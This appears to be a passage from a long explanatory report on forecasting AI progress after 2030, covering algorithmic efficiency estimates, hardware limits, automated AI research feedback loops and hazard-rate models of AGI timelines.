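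Epoch AI also considers the evidence on reinforcement learning too limited to support such a precise conclusion. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its chart, and Ord had to estimate the slopes from a few points. In another study, a better training method more than doubled the slope, although at a much smaller scale.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compared the cost of AI agents with what people would charge for the same work. If a one-hour task costs $100 in wages and $3 in computation, and a ten-hour task costs $1,000 and $30, the agent's cost grows tenfold but stays at 3% of the human cost. In Redwood Research's analysis, this ratio didn't increase from one leading model to the next for tasks at the limit of each model's ability. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the time horizon doubled about every three months.

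Redwood Research's comparison is more relevant for a company deciding whether to use AI, and it makes it unlikely that rising costs are behind the growth in time horizons. Ord's concern still applies to the newest abilities, especially if computing power is scarce. In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise the price of the best models and push everyday users towards smaller ones. Some of this may have begun. Spending data from Ramp, reported by Fortune (2026), show that the price American businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents in September. Leading models' share of their usage also fell, from 53% to 45% in about a month, so part of the saving came from choosing weaker models.

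### How researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic progress is hard to measure because leading developers change many things at once and publish very little about them.

One statistical solution comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who collected hundreds of published models in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) and looked for improvement that growth in model size and data couldn't explain. They found that the computation needed for a given result had fallen by a factor of 2.8 a year, or about 22,000 in roughly a decade. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure technological progress, as the growth left over after accounting for capital and labour. The leftover also includes any errors in the rest of the calculation. One reanalysis suggested that the total was about ten times too high, which would reduce the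 annual rate to a factor of a little over two.

Prices offer another way to estimate efficiency. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the computation. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices for these models fell about threefold a year after excluding the effect of cheaper hardware. This estimate covers the cost of running models, so its agreement with the estimate for training may be partly a coincidence.

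Estimates are much higher when they are based on how quickly later developers can match an older model. In a rough analysis published in late 2025, Aaron Scher found that the training compute needed to reach a given capability had fallen 16- to 60-fold a year since 2023. His figure includes training after pretraining, which Ho and colleagues left out. The switch to reasoning models alone may have been equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Developers who are catching up can also train their models on the output of better ones, which the developer of the world's best model can't do.

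A forecast of the best models' effective compute should therefore use a figure much closer to 3 than to 60. The higher figures are more useful for predicting how soon smaller companies, or countries with fewer chips, will have an ability that already exists.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Most estimates of algorithmic progress assume that a better method saves the same proportion of computation for every model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) makes this assumption in its main analysis but notes that some methods could help large models much more than small ones. If so, some of the apparent progress in algorithms comes from growth in computing power.

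Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by removing improvements from small models one at a time. Most gave a gain of less than a factor of two. The separate gains multiply to 21.7, but the improvements together gave only 7.9, because some of them solve the same problem. Even with generous estimates for better data and other changes the team couldn't test, the total stayed below 100, far short of 22,000.

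The researchers found most of the missing progress when they compared models of different sizes. Before 2017, the best language models were usually LSTMs, which process text one word at a time. Transformers, the design behind current models, can process many words at once. In the experiments, the Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the researchers demanded better predictions. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, where the trend for notable models stood in 2023, it came to 352-fold. The Chinchilla law's better balance between model size and data added another factor of 3.7, and the remaining improvements added 2.6:

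352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

This is still 6.5 times less than the estimate by Ho and colleagues. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes that depend on size account for 88% of it.

The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline. Sparse Transformers have a constant twofold efficiency advantage over ordinary Transformers, but their advantage over LSTMs grows as developers build larger models, by 63% a year on recent trends. A forecaster using LSTMs as the baseline would therefore report rapid algorithmic progress even if nobody had invented anything new.

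If this is right, slower growth in computing power would also slow algorithmic progress. Suppose algorithms now improve threefold a year while training compute quadruples, and 88% of the algorithmic improvement, on a logarithmic scale, depends on growth in compute. If compute growth falls to 1.56 times a year, algorithmic progress also falls to about 1.56 times a year. Effective compute, the product of the two, then grows 2.4 times a year, compared with 4.7 if algorithms had kept improving threefold. Researchers might also overlook useful ideas, because a method that works best in very large models can look unimpressive in a small experiment.

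The evidence for this is suggestive but far from conclusive. The models had no more than 29 million parameters, and small errors in the slopes become large when extrapolated to 2023 budgets. Ho and colleagues looked for a similar effect in their data and found very little, though their data were noisier. The experiments also stop at methods from 2023, so they don't cover reasoning models. The direction of the effect seems more reliable than the 88% figure.

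### What a tenfold gain would be worth

Suppose a developer has a fixed budget of $1 billion per training run and wants 1,000 times the effective compute that this buys at the end of 2026. If price-performance improves 1.4 times a year and algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the effective compute the budget buys grows 4.2 times a year and reaches the target in 4.8 years. If a breakthrough makes training ten times as efficient, the remaining hundredfold increase takes 3.2 years.

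| Yearly improvement at a fixed budget | Date without the breakthrough | Date with it | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 times (algorithms improve threefold) | Late 2031 | Early 2030 | 1.6 years |
| 2.1 times (algorithms improve 1.5 times) | 2036 | 2033 | 3.1 years |
| 1.4 times (only price-performance improves) | 2047 | 2040 | 6.8 years |

A breakthrough therefore saves more time when everything else is improving slowly. It can save time even if it doesn't arrive immediately. In the first row, the developer saves the full 1.6 years if the breakthrough comes before early 2030, and about ten months if it comes at the start of 2031.

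Forecasters can easily count such a gain twice. Algorithmic progress of threefold a year compounds to tenfold every 2.1 years, so a forecast that assumes this rate already assumes a steady supply of new ideas. A tenfold discovery brings the forecast date forward only if it comes on top of that supply.

### Improvements that could matter by 2030

**Sparser models.** A sparse model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek V4-Pro uses only about 3% of its parameters at a time. Gundlach and colleagues cite estimates that sparse models need about half as much training compute as models that use all their parameters for every token. Developers could make models even sparser, but they would still have to keep the whole model in memory and move data between experts on different chips. Experts also seem to need a minimum size. *The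 Price of Progress* found that ordinary models were the cheapest way to get low scores on GPQA Diamond, while sparse models were cheapest for higher scores. Many of the sparse models were also newer, so other improvements may explain some of their advantage.

**Distillation** means training a small model to imitate a larger one. It is an important reason abilities become cheap so soon after they first appear, but it does little to reduce the cost of the next leading model, because someone has to train the larger model first. Epoch AI expects that models below a certain size won't become good general agents however they are trained. It also warns that heavily distilled models tend to be brittle and do better on benchmarks than in other work, so the price of reaching a given benchmark score may exaggerate the savings.

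**Lower numerical precision.** A chip can do roughly twice as many operations per second when each number takes half as many bits, and it moves only half as much data. Developers used to train mostly with 16-bit numbers, but several now use 8-bit numbers. In 2025, Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens using mostly 4-bit numbers, and the model's test results were close to those of an 8-bit version. Going from 16 bits to 4 could quadruple the speed of the arithmetic, although some parts of training still need more precise numbers. There isn't much left to gain after that, because a number can't have fewer than one bit. Epoch AI's 2030 projections already include part of this saving.

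**Faster serving software.** A language model normally produces one token at a time, and for each one the chip reads an enormous number of weights from memory. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together. In early experiments, this made models two to three times as fast without changing their answers. Other techniques shrink or share the memory a model needs for long texts. These savings also help with training, because reinforcement learning requires a model to write huge numbers of attempts.

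Better hardware is easing the memory problem too. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold. The estimate uses chip sales and an index that accounts for memory and connections between chips, so it reflects newer chips but not better software. That pace may not continue. According to an Epoch AI hardware study summarised by Longterm Wiki, memory capacity and speed have doubled about every four years, compared with every 2.3 years for computing speed.

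**Training at several distant sites** would let a developer use spare electricity in many places when no single site has enough. In a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps before the sites combine their results. This reduced communication about 500-fold in an experiment with eight groups of chips. A year later, Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model across three continents. Leading models are far larger, and training can become less efficient if the sites go very long without combining results. The method doesn't reduce the number of operations, so it would relieve a shortage of power more than a shortage of money. It suits reinforcement learning particularly well, since distant sites can generate attempts without exchanging data at every step.

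**Specialised chips.** Google's TPUs, which leave out much of what a general-purpose processor needs, are already used on a very large scale. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. Some startups want to build even more specialised chips that can run only Transformers. Such a chip could be much faster, but it takes years to design and could become worthless if developers switched to a different kind of model. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers brought most of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues identified, so the next large improvement could also come from a new architecture and make Transformer-only chips obsolete. Specialised chips also need the same scarce factories and memory as other AI chips.

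All of these methods are already in use or have worked in models of a useful size, so they could matter by 2030. But their gains overlap. Distillation and faster software mainly reduce the cost of running models, while lower precision and better chips may already be counted in the price-performance trend.

### Physical limits and new kinds of computer

Chips can still become much more energy-efficient. In 2023, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the physical limit on the efficiency of ordinary silicon processors, based on the energy needed to switch transistors, charge the wires between them and make up for leaking current. Their central estimate was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, about 200 times what processors could do at the time. If efficiency keeps doubling every three years, as the study summarised by Longterm Wiki found, chips would take about 23 years to reach that limit.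 The limit therefore can't explain a slowdown around 2030, although manufacturing problems could stop progress well before chips reach it.

Optical computers use light for some of their arithmetic. Light passes through a network of tiny components that change its brightness, and these changes carry out many multiplications at once with very little heat. In 2025, the company Lightmatter showed a processor that could run several standard neural networks at 65.5 trillion operations per second on about 80 watts. This is about 0.8 trillion operations per joule, less than the roughly 1.4 trillion an H100 achieves at a similar precision. Much of the energy goes into converting signals between electronics and light, and data is hard to store optically. Light is already useful for connecting chips, and this use could help much sooner than optical arithmetic.

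In-memory computing avoids moving the weights because the memory cells that store them also do the multiplication, as electric currents flow through the cells and add up. An IBM chip from 2023 reached up to 12.4 trillion operations per joule, several times the efficiency of an H100. But it could hold only about 17 million weights, so storing all of DeepSeek V4-Pro would take more than 90,000 such chips. The cells are also noisy, and their values drift over time. A trained model can still work despite some noise and drift, but training requires precise, repeated changes to the weights. The first large uses are therefore more likely to be running small models than training leading ones.

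Reversible computing could in principle go beyond the energy-efficiency limits of present chips. Erasing one bit of information releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature. A reversible circuit avoids this by keeping enough information to run each step backwards, and it reuses much of its signal energy in the next step. Researchers have so far built only small test circuits.

Optical, in-memory and reversible chips are unlikely to have much effect on leading training runs before 2030. Chips for those runs have to be in production by about 2029, and the new designs would first need manufacturing lines, reliable software and several rounds of testing. They could matter in the later 2030s, particularly if electricity becomes the main constraint. Reversible chips have the added disadvantage of saving the most energy when they run slowly. A developer would therefore need many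 more of them to finish a training run on time, and chips currently cost far more than the electricity they use.

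## Slower computing growth, automated research and the pace of progress

If computing power grows more slowly in the 2030s, AI will probably improve more slowly too. AI systems could prevent this by doing much of the research themselves and finding methods that get more out of existing chips. How far automated research can make up for slower growth in computing power is one of the largest uncertainties in any forecast beyond 2030.

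### If research depends only on computing power

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) calculates how long a slowdown in the growth of computing power would delay AI progress if nothing made up for it. It starts from the observation that METR's time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, while the computing power OpenAI used for research and training had also grown at a roughly constant rate. In the paper's model, the growth in computing power causes the growth in the time horizon.

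The first equation links the time horizon to effective compute:

time horizon = F(A × C)

C is training compute, and A is the quality of the algorithms, measured by how much they multiply the value of each operation. F can be almost any smooth function at this stage.

Another equation describes research. It comes from a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones:

yearly gain in A = constant × A^(1 − β) × E^λ

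E is the computing power developers use for experiments, λ is how strongly extra experiments speed up research, and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is above zero, the same amount of experimentation gives a smaller percentage improvement as A rises. Experiments use far more computing power than final training runs. At OpenAI, they took about 90% of research computing in 2024, according to an Epoch AI estimate.

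When E grows steadily, A settles into steady growth as well. If A grew any faster, ideas would become harder to find more quickly than experiments expanded, and growth would fall back. This gives:

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

These are logarithmic growth rates, so tripling in a year counts as ln 3, or 1.10. If companies keep dividing their computing power between training and experiments in the same proportions, C and E grow at the same rate. The equations then combine into one:

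growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of computing power

γ measures how strongly the time horizon responds to effective compute. The 1 in the bracket is the direct effect of larger training runs, and λ/β is the indirect effect through research. Since both trends had been steady for years, Whitfill and colleagues inferred that γ had been constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

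They estimate γ at about 0.45, so ten times as much effective compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long. They also cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these values, if computing power quadruples every year, the time horizon doubles every 6.8 months, very close to METR's original figure.

The same equation shows what a slowdown would do. Suppose computing power has been tripling every year while the time horizon doubles every four months, and then computing power grows only 1.5 times a year:

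ln 3 ÷ ln 1.5 = 1.10 ÷ 0.41 ≈ 2.7

Each doubling now takes 2.7 times as long, or about 11 months. A seven-month doubling time would become 19 months.

A slowdown delays distant milestones the most, because more of the progress towards them happens at the slower rate. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months from 16 hours in April 2026, it reaches 100 working years in April 2034. If computing growth falls from 3 to 1.5 times a year at the start of 2030, it reaches 100 working years in August 2041 instead. Tasks that take one working year are delayed by only eight months, because AI can nearly complete them by the start of 2030.

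### The test with Llama and Qwen

The model predicts that, if algorithms stay the same, the time horizon rises by the same factor each time training compute doubles. Whitfill and colleagues tested this prediction on two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each developer used much the same methods for models of very different sizes, so differences in ability within a family come mainly from training compute.

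They plotted the logarithm of the time horizon against the logarithm of training compute and fitted lines with the same slope but a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The slope explained 91% of the remaining variation among 30 data points, which spanned about four orders of magnitude of training compute.

The largest models did slightly worse than the line predicts, possibly because Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the largest had too little data for its size. When the researchers used the Chinchilla law to correct for this, the fit improved to 95%.

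This supports the first equation but provides no evidence about how computing power affects research. The test also covers only two model families, and the researchers inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks. They measured Llama on METR's own tasks, but less carefully than METR usually does.

Even after the correction, a flattening curve fits the results slightly better than a straight line does. Slower computing growth delays AI that can do week-long tasks by two years if the forecast uses the straight line, and by seven if it uses the curve.

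### From 2029 to 2033, and what has happened since

Whitfill and colleagues based their main forecast on OpenAI's projections of its spending on computing, which The Information reported in September 2025. In this forecast, computing power follows its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. The researchers assumed that the growth rate projected for 2029 to 2030 would continue after 2030, and that price-performance would keep improving as it had since 2018.

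AI then completes month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The 80% time horizon is shorter, so it has more doublings left before it reaches a month when the slowdown begins.

The dates are already outdated. Extending the old trend from o3's time horizon of 110 minutes in spring 2025 would have put week-long tasks in late 2027, but METR found in its November 2026 update that recent models had already reached that length. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, would take only two more doublings. Even if each doubling took 11 months from now on, AI would reach month-long tasks in September 2028.

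The 80% forecast is less clearly wrong. Leading models managed about three hours at that reliability in September 2026, so they need almost six doublings to reach a working month. They would get there in August 2028 if each doubling takes four months, or in December 2031 if each takes 11.

The recent acceleration is a bigger problem for the model than the missed dates. If the time horizon follows computing power, its doubling time can fall from seven months to four only if computing power grows 1.75 times as fast in logarithmic terms, or 11 times a year instead of 4. But OpenAI's spending on computing has been tripling every year and Anthropic's has been quadrupling, so their computing power has grown about four to six times a year after allowing for cheaper computation.

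Part of the gap may come from METR's change of tasks. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks also likely contributed, by giving developers a much more productive use for their chips. That could have been a one-time improvement, after which progress again follows computing power from a higher level. AI may also have begun to speed up algorithmic research, a possibility the model excludes by assuming that only computing power limits experiments. If the improvement happened only once, progress would slow when computing growth falls, though AI-assisted research could prevent that.

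### Adding research labour

In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues let research depend on people as well as computing power, giving labour a weight of two thirds and computing power one third, based on an earlier estimate for OpenAI. Adding people to the model doesn't change the result much. OpenAI's staff has grown 1.6-fold a year, so halving the growth of computing power would still lower the growth of the time horizon by about 45%, compared with 50% in the simple version.

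AI agents that do research could change the forecast a great deal, because their number can grow much faster than the number of human researchers. In this version of the model, if computing growth falls from 3 times a year to 1.5 times, research labour has to grow 6.7 times a year to keep the time horizon on its old path. No company could hire people that quickly, but it might be able to add AI agents at that rate, at least for a while. The agents also need chips.

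The use of AI agents in research can increase suddenly. OpenAI reports that its agents' total running time was still below its research staff's total working time before June 2026. By mid-August, the agents were running for 3.1 standard workdays for every workday of human labour. If an hour of agent time were worth an hour of a researcher's time, total research labour would have more than doubled over the summer.

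It almost certainly isn't worth that much. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end still adds a workday to the total. The equation also lets extra labour substitute for computing power without limit, although more researchers are of little use without chips for their experiments.

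### When the research feedback loop sustains itself

AI's contribution to research can grow as AI improves. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a loop in which AI designs better software, which makes AI more capable and able to design still better software. This feedback loop could in principle keep accelerating even if computing power and human staff stopped growing.

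Whether automated research makes progress accelerate depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose that AI does all the research and that doubling research effort doubles the speed of research. Each time algorithmic efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling then takes less time than the last if it requires less than twice as much work, and more time if it requires more than twice as much, even with the additional researchers.

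In the table, the first doubling takes one year in every case. Ten doublings make algorithms about 1,000 times as efficient.

| Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.74 times | 13% less | 6 years |
| 2 times | The same | 10 years |
| 2.3 times | 15% more | 20 years |

Small differences in how quickly research gets harder therefore lead to large differences in progress over a decade. In the top row, growth would in theory become infinite in less than eight years, so some other limit would have to stop it.

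Tom Cunningham and other economists estimated how close AI is to this point. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, they multiply three quantities:

- how much algorithms improve when research effort grows
- how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve

The loop sustains itself if the product is greater than one. The economists set the first quantity at about one because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, where doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points. The product then exceeds one if each additional point raises research effort by at least 15%, because doubling algorithmic efficiency would then double research effort.

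The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no clear benefit. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a later survey Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. At that rate, a doubling of algorithmic efficiency would raise research effort by only about 50%. With no growth in staff or computing power, each doubling would take about a third longer than the last.

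The economists think the fourfold estimate is probably too high, which would put AI further below the threshold. But their other numbers are also uncertain. They cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year, including gains from everything developers do after pretraining. If research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, which a fourfold gain in productivity would already meet but a twofold gain, or 4% per point, would not.

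The benefit per point may also have risen recently, which an average would not show. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, the benefit would be 19% per point, above the threshold of 15%. The economists don't claim this has happened, but they expect the benefit per point to be rising. Their calculation makes it unlikely that the loop was self-sustaining on average from early 2025 to mid-2026, but it is much weaker evidence about 2030.

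Faster progress wouldn't show whether AI self-improvement had become self-amplifying. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback from AI to AI research with the rate at which research gets harder, and finds that the loop can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible. Progress can also be fast without being self-amplifying, for example because researchers have become more productive for other reasons. The recent 1.9-fold speed-up on Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index could therefore have happened with or without a self-amplifying loop. In the same model, the loop can span the whole industry, with companies benefiting from each other's improvements even though none could sustain the acceleration alone.

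### What the companies measure

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring the speedup requires evidence from inside AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to publish such evidence, but most of it measures how much work AI does rather than how much faster research goes.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates AI's role in research and development from 0 (no role) to 5 (no human involvement). At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. AI led or collaborated closely with people on more than 90% of the work. It had not reached level 5 in any area.

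AI can do a large share of the work without speeding up the whole by as much. If Claude's 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. The actual effect could be larger, because AI also helps with the rest, or smaller, if people have to spend much of the saved time supervising.

Anthropic also reported that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as from 2021 to 2024. Because coding is only part of research, Kwa (2026) estimated the effect on a researcher's total output using several standard economic models of how coding and other work combine. All of them implied that coding agents had at least doubled total output, as long as each line of code was as useful as before. Others at METR, where Kwa works, disagree with his assumptions. AI can easily write longer code than a person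 would, and The Decoder reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck at Anthropic.

Staff surveys measure productivity more directly but tend to be optimistic. METR (2026) notes that public surveys have generally found larger gains from AI than field experiments have. In its own survey, technical workers estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable or productive, well below the estimate from Anthropic's staff. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* warns that well-calibrated answers to such questions are difficult to get. It also criticises Anthropic's risk assessment for overlooking that AI might greatly accelerate research before it can do all of the work.

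OpenAI reports that people still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of the text that agents produced. The company's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since it began counting in January 2025, but they also had much more computing power, so it isn't clear how much of the increase came from AI.

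The success rates also leave out tasks whose outcome the company's automatic classifier couldn't determine, which may well be the less clear-cut tasks on which AI does worst. This fits Naam's argument that benchmark scores exaggerate progress in daily research. It also matters for the economists' calculation, because they measure capability with an index built from benchmarks. If a point on that index brings less improvement in actual research than it used to, AI could keep gaining points without getting closer to a self-sustaining loop.

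### Waiting for experiments

The loop could still fail if AI researchers run out of computing power for their experiments. This happens in the version of Whitfill and colleagues' model that includes labour, if AI does all the research, its workforce doubles whenever algorithmic efficiency doubles, and computing power for experiments is fixed. Each doubling of the workforce then supports only 0.64 of a further doubling in efficiency, so progress slows down. Better algorithms would also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If they reduced it in full proportion to the efficiency gain, the figure would rise to 0.95, still just below the threshold of one.

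Events at OpenAI suggest that computing power is scarce in AI research. In August 2026, the company restricted work on Astra, its most capable type of model, for security reasons. Over the following week, the chips allocated to training experiments with Astra fell by 59%, but researchers quickly found other uses for the chips, and increased allocation to other models offset about 85% of the decrease. This shows that the researchers had more experiments to run than chips to run them on, but not how much more progress extra chips would have brought.

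Benefiting from better algorithms may also require larger training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which algorithms can't improve AI any further once they need more training compute than is available. Automated researchers might then discover excellent methods that nobody could use for years. Gundlach and colleagues' evidence that algorithmic improvements help large models the most is consistent with this. But developers may have found such methods because they expected ever larger models, and might look for different ones if computing power became scarce.

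Some kinds of AI-assisted progress will end because they reach a fixed limit. If a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, even a perfect AI engineer can only double the program's speed. The economists expect AI to help most with this kind of work, where it is easy to check whether a change has worked, and less with designing new types of model. This could produce a burst of progress that ends when the parts AI is bad at improving hold back everything else.

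### Dividing the work among many AI researchers

Even with plenty of chips, a million AI researchers may not achieve much more than a thousand would. Most growth models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that this can't be right. If a robot factory hired every engineer in the world, its productivity still wouldn't double in ten minutes, because the engineers would have to find possible improvements, make them and test them, usually several times over.

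Some steps in AI research have to happen in order. If each major experiment takes two months and depends on the result of the previous one, researchers can complete only six rounds a year. If each round makes algorithms 20% more efficient, they become three times as efficient in a year. A tenfold gain would require a 47% improvement per round. More researchers could prepare better experiments and run more of them side by side, but only faster chips or better ways to learn from small tests would shorten the rounds.

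Automated researchers also have to avoid repeating each other's work. Copies of one AI model tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes, so a very large group may explore fewer possibilities than a small group of people who think differently. But copies can share code and results immediately, and a new copy needs no training. Trammell therefore expects a large one-time improvement when AI replaces human researchers, but also a limit to how many AI researchers can be put to use.

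Progress after that depends on how quickly AI gets better at dividing and combining research. Trammell calls the tools for this "parallelisation technology" and gives the example of Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents. If these tools improve at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual condition for a self-sustaining loop still applies. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than AI technology in general, progress still accelerates without limit, but over a longer period. If they only keep up with ordinary technological progress, automation may make growth permanently faster without making it accelerate.

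This makes the historical evidence less conclusive than it seems. If algorithms have improved faster than research effort has grown, that normally suggests full automation would lead to an explosion. But the record comes from a time when companies had too few researchers, so it reveals little about what happens when there are too many to coordinate. Trammell claims only that hardly anyone has measured how serious coordination problems are, not that they will prevent or even delay an explosion.

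### Faster research without faster progress elsewhere

AI could accelerate its own research without becoming much better at most other work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. The research feedback loop requires only the narrow ones. If they improve rapidly while the broad ones lack data, progress could be extraordinary in mathematics and programming but much slower in management or medicine.

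*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* makes the stronger argument that AI can't get good at solving problems without a source of problems, and that for many kinds of work the only source is slow interaction with the real world. On this view, a data centre full of brilliant AI researchers couldn't produce an AI that was good at everything. Companies would first have to use AI widely and let it learn from the results.

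AI's need for experience is a serious obstacle if it stays as large as it is now, and a much smaller one if automated researchers find a good method of continual learning. It makes a delay between faster AI research and broader effects likely, but forecasters can't infer from it whether that delay will last one year or fifteen.

### What would narrow the range

Two forecasters who agree about computing power in the 2030s can still disagree widely about AI progress. In the earlier scenario, computing growth falls from 3 to 1.5 times a year in 2030, after a period in which the time horizon doubled every seven months. A forecaster who thinks research depends only on computing power expects AI to complete tasks of 100 working years in 2041. One who thinks AI labour can fully compensate for the slower computing growth expects this in 2034, and one who expects a self-sustaining loop has no obvious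 reason to predict a date as late as 2034.

Anthropic's scenarios cover a similar range. According to The Decoder, they include a stall caused by shortages of chips or energy, a world where people stay in charge but a company of 100 can do the work of 10,000 or more, and full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because it sees no flattening in AI progress so far. That is weak evidence about the 2030s, since a stall might come from slower growth in computing power, and that growth hasn't slowed yet.

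The most useful thing to measure would be how much faster research goes when a company adds AI labour without adding computing power for experiments. An earlier attempt to estimate this effect from changes in wages and chip prices was inconclusive. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. Such an experiment would be expensive with human researchers, so the paper suggests varying the amount of AI labour instead. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both, but their answers could be as unreliable as those in other surveys.

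Trammell proposes a related test in which researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making the training of a small language model more efficient, and measure how much each group achieves in a fixed time. This would show how many agents can work together before they start to duplicate work. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show how quickly that number can rise. Keeping the time fixed separates the difficulty of working together from the gradual exhaustion of easy ideas.

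Companies could also publish how they divide their research budgets among staff, experiments and running AI agents. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell how fast total research effort is growing. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but a rise from 0.01% to 1% would mean something very different from a rise from 0.5% to 50%. Outside evaluators may soon be able to check such figures. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give several organisations access to its internal systems and data comparable to that of its own employees.

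A single measurement would cover only one generation of AI. The economists' estimate of 9% per point is an average over almost a year and a half, during which AI went from being of doubtful use in engineers' work to leading a substantial share of it. Companies would have to repeat the experiments with each new model, using the same tasks and amount of computing power, to see whether the figure is rising towards the threshold.

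## Spreading probability over the years after 2030

A forecaster who has considered money, chips, data and automated research still has to combine them into one forecast. A single date such as 2035 doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is. Careful forecasters therefore give a probability for each year, or at least for enough dates that readers can estimate the rest.

### The hazard rate

The hazard rate is the probability that an event happens in a given year if it hasn't happened before. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2027, and the same chance in every later year that begins without it. Its chance of arriving in 2028 is then 9%, because there is only a 90% chance that 2028 begins without it. The chance that AGI still hasn't arrived falls below one half in the seventh year:

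by the end of 2032: 0.9⁶ = 0.53

by the end of 2033: 0.9⁷ = 0.48

The median date is therefore 2033. But if the forecaster thinks progress will slow after 2030, the rate should drop. There is a 66% chance that AGI has not arrived by the start of 2031. At a rate of 3% a year from then on, that chance takes nine years to fall below one half, so the median becomes 2039. At 2% a year, the median becomes 2044.

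| Yearly chance after 2030 | 25% chance by | Median | 90% chance by | Chance by the end of 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2029 | 2033 | 2048 | 92% |
| 3% | 2029 | 2039 | 2092 | 64% |
| 2% | 2029 | 2044 | 2124 | 56% |

These forecasts are identical until the end of 2030, yet their medians are up to 11 years apart. The medians differ so much because the chance of AGI has reached only 34% when the rate drops. With 16% a year until 2030, it would already be just over 50%, and the median would be 2030 whatever the later rate. Two people who disagree only about whether the rate over the next few years is 10% or 16% can therefore have medians nine years apart. Comparing the probabilities they give for AGI by 2030 and by 2050 would show much more about their disagreement than comparing their medians.

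### Why the yearly chance might fall

80,000 Hours argues that powerful AI is most likely to arrive while computing power and the research workforce are growing fastest. Nobody knows how much effective compute AGI requires. Each increase either reaches the required amount or shows that more is needed, and a year of fast growth covers a wider range of possible amounts than a year of slow growth.

Effective compute has grown about 12-fold a year on the organisation's figures. It might grow only 2.4-fold if chip factories became the limit and algorithmic progress slowed as well. Assume that AGI is equally likely to require a tenfold increase from any starting point. A yearly chance of 10% then becomes:

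1 − 0.9^(ln 2.4 ÷ ln 12) = 3.6%

The median in the example would be 2038. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year despite the shortage of chips, the yearly chance would be just over 6% and the median 2035.

Hastings-Woodhouse similarly argues in *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI* that a trillion-dollar cluster is probably close to the most the US economy could sustain.

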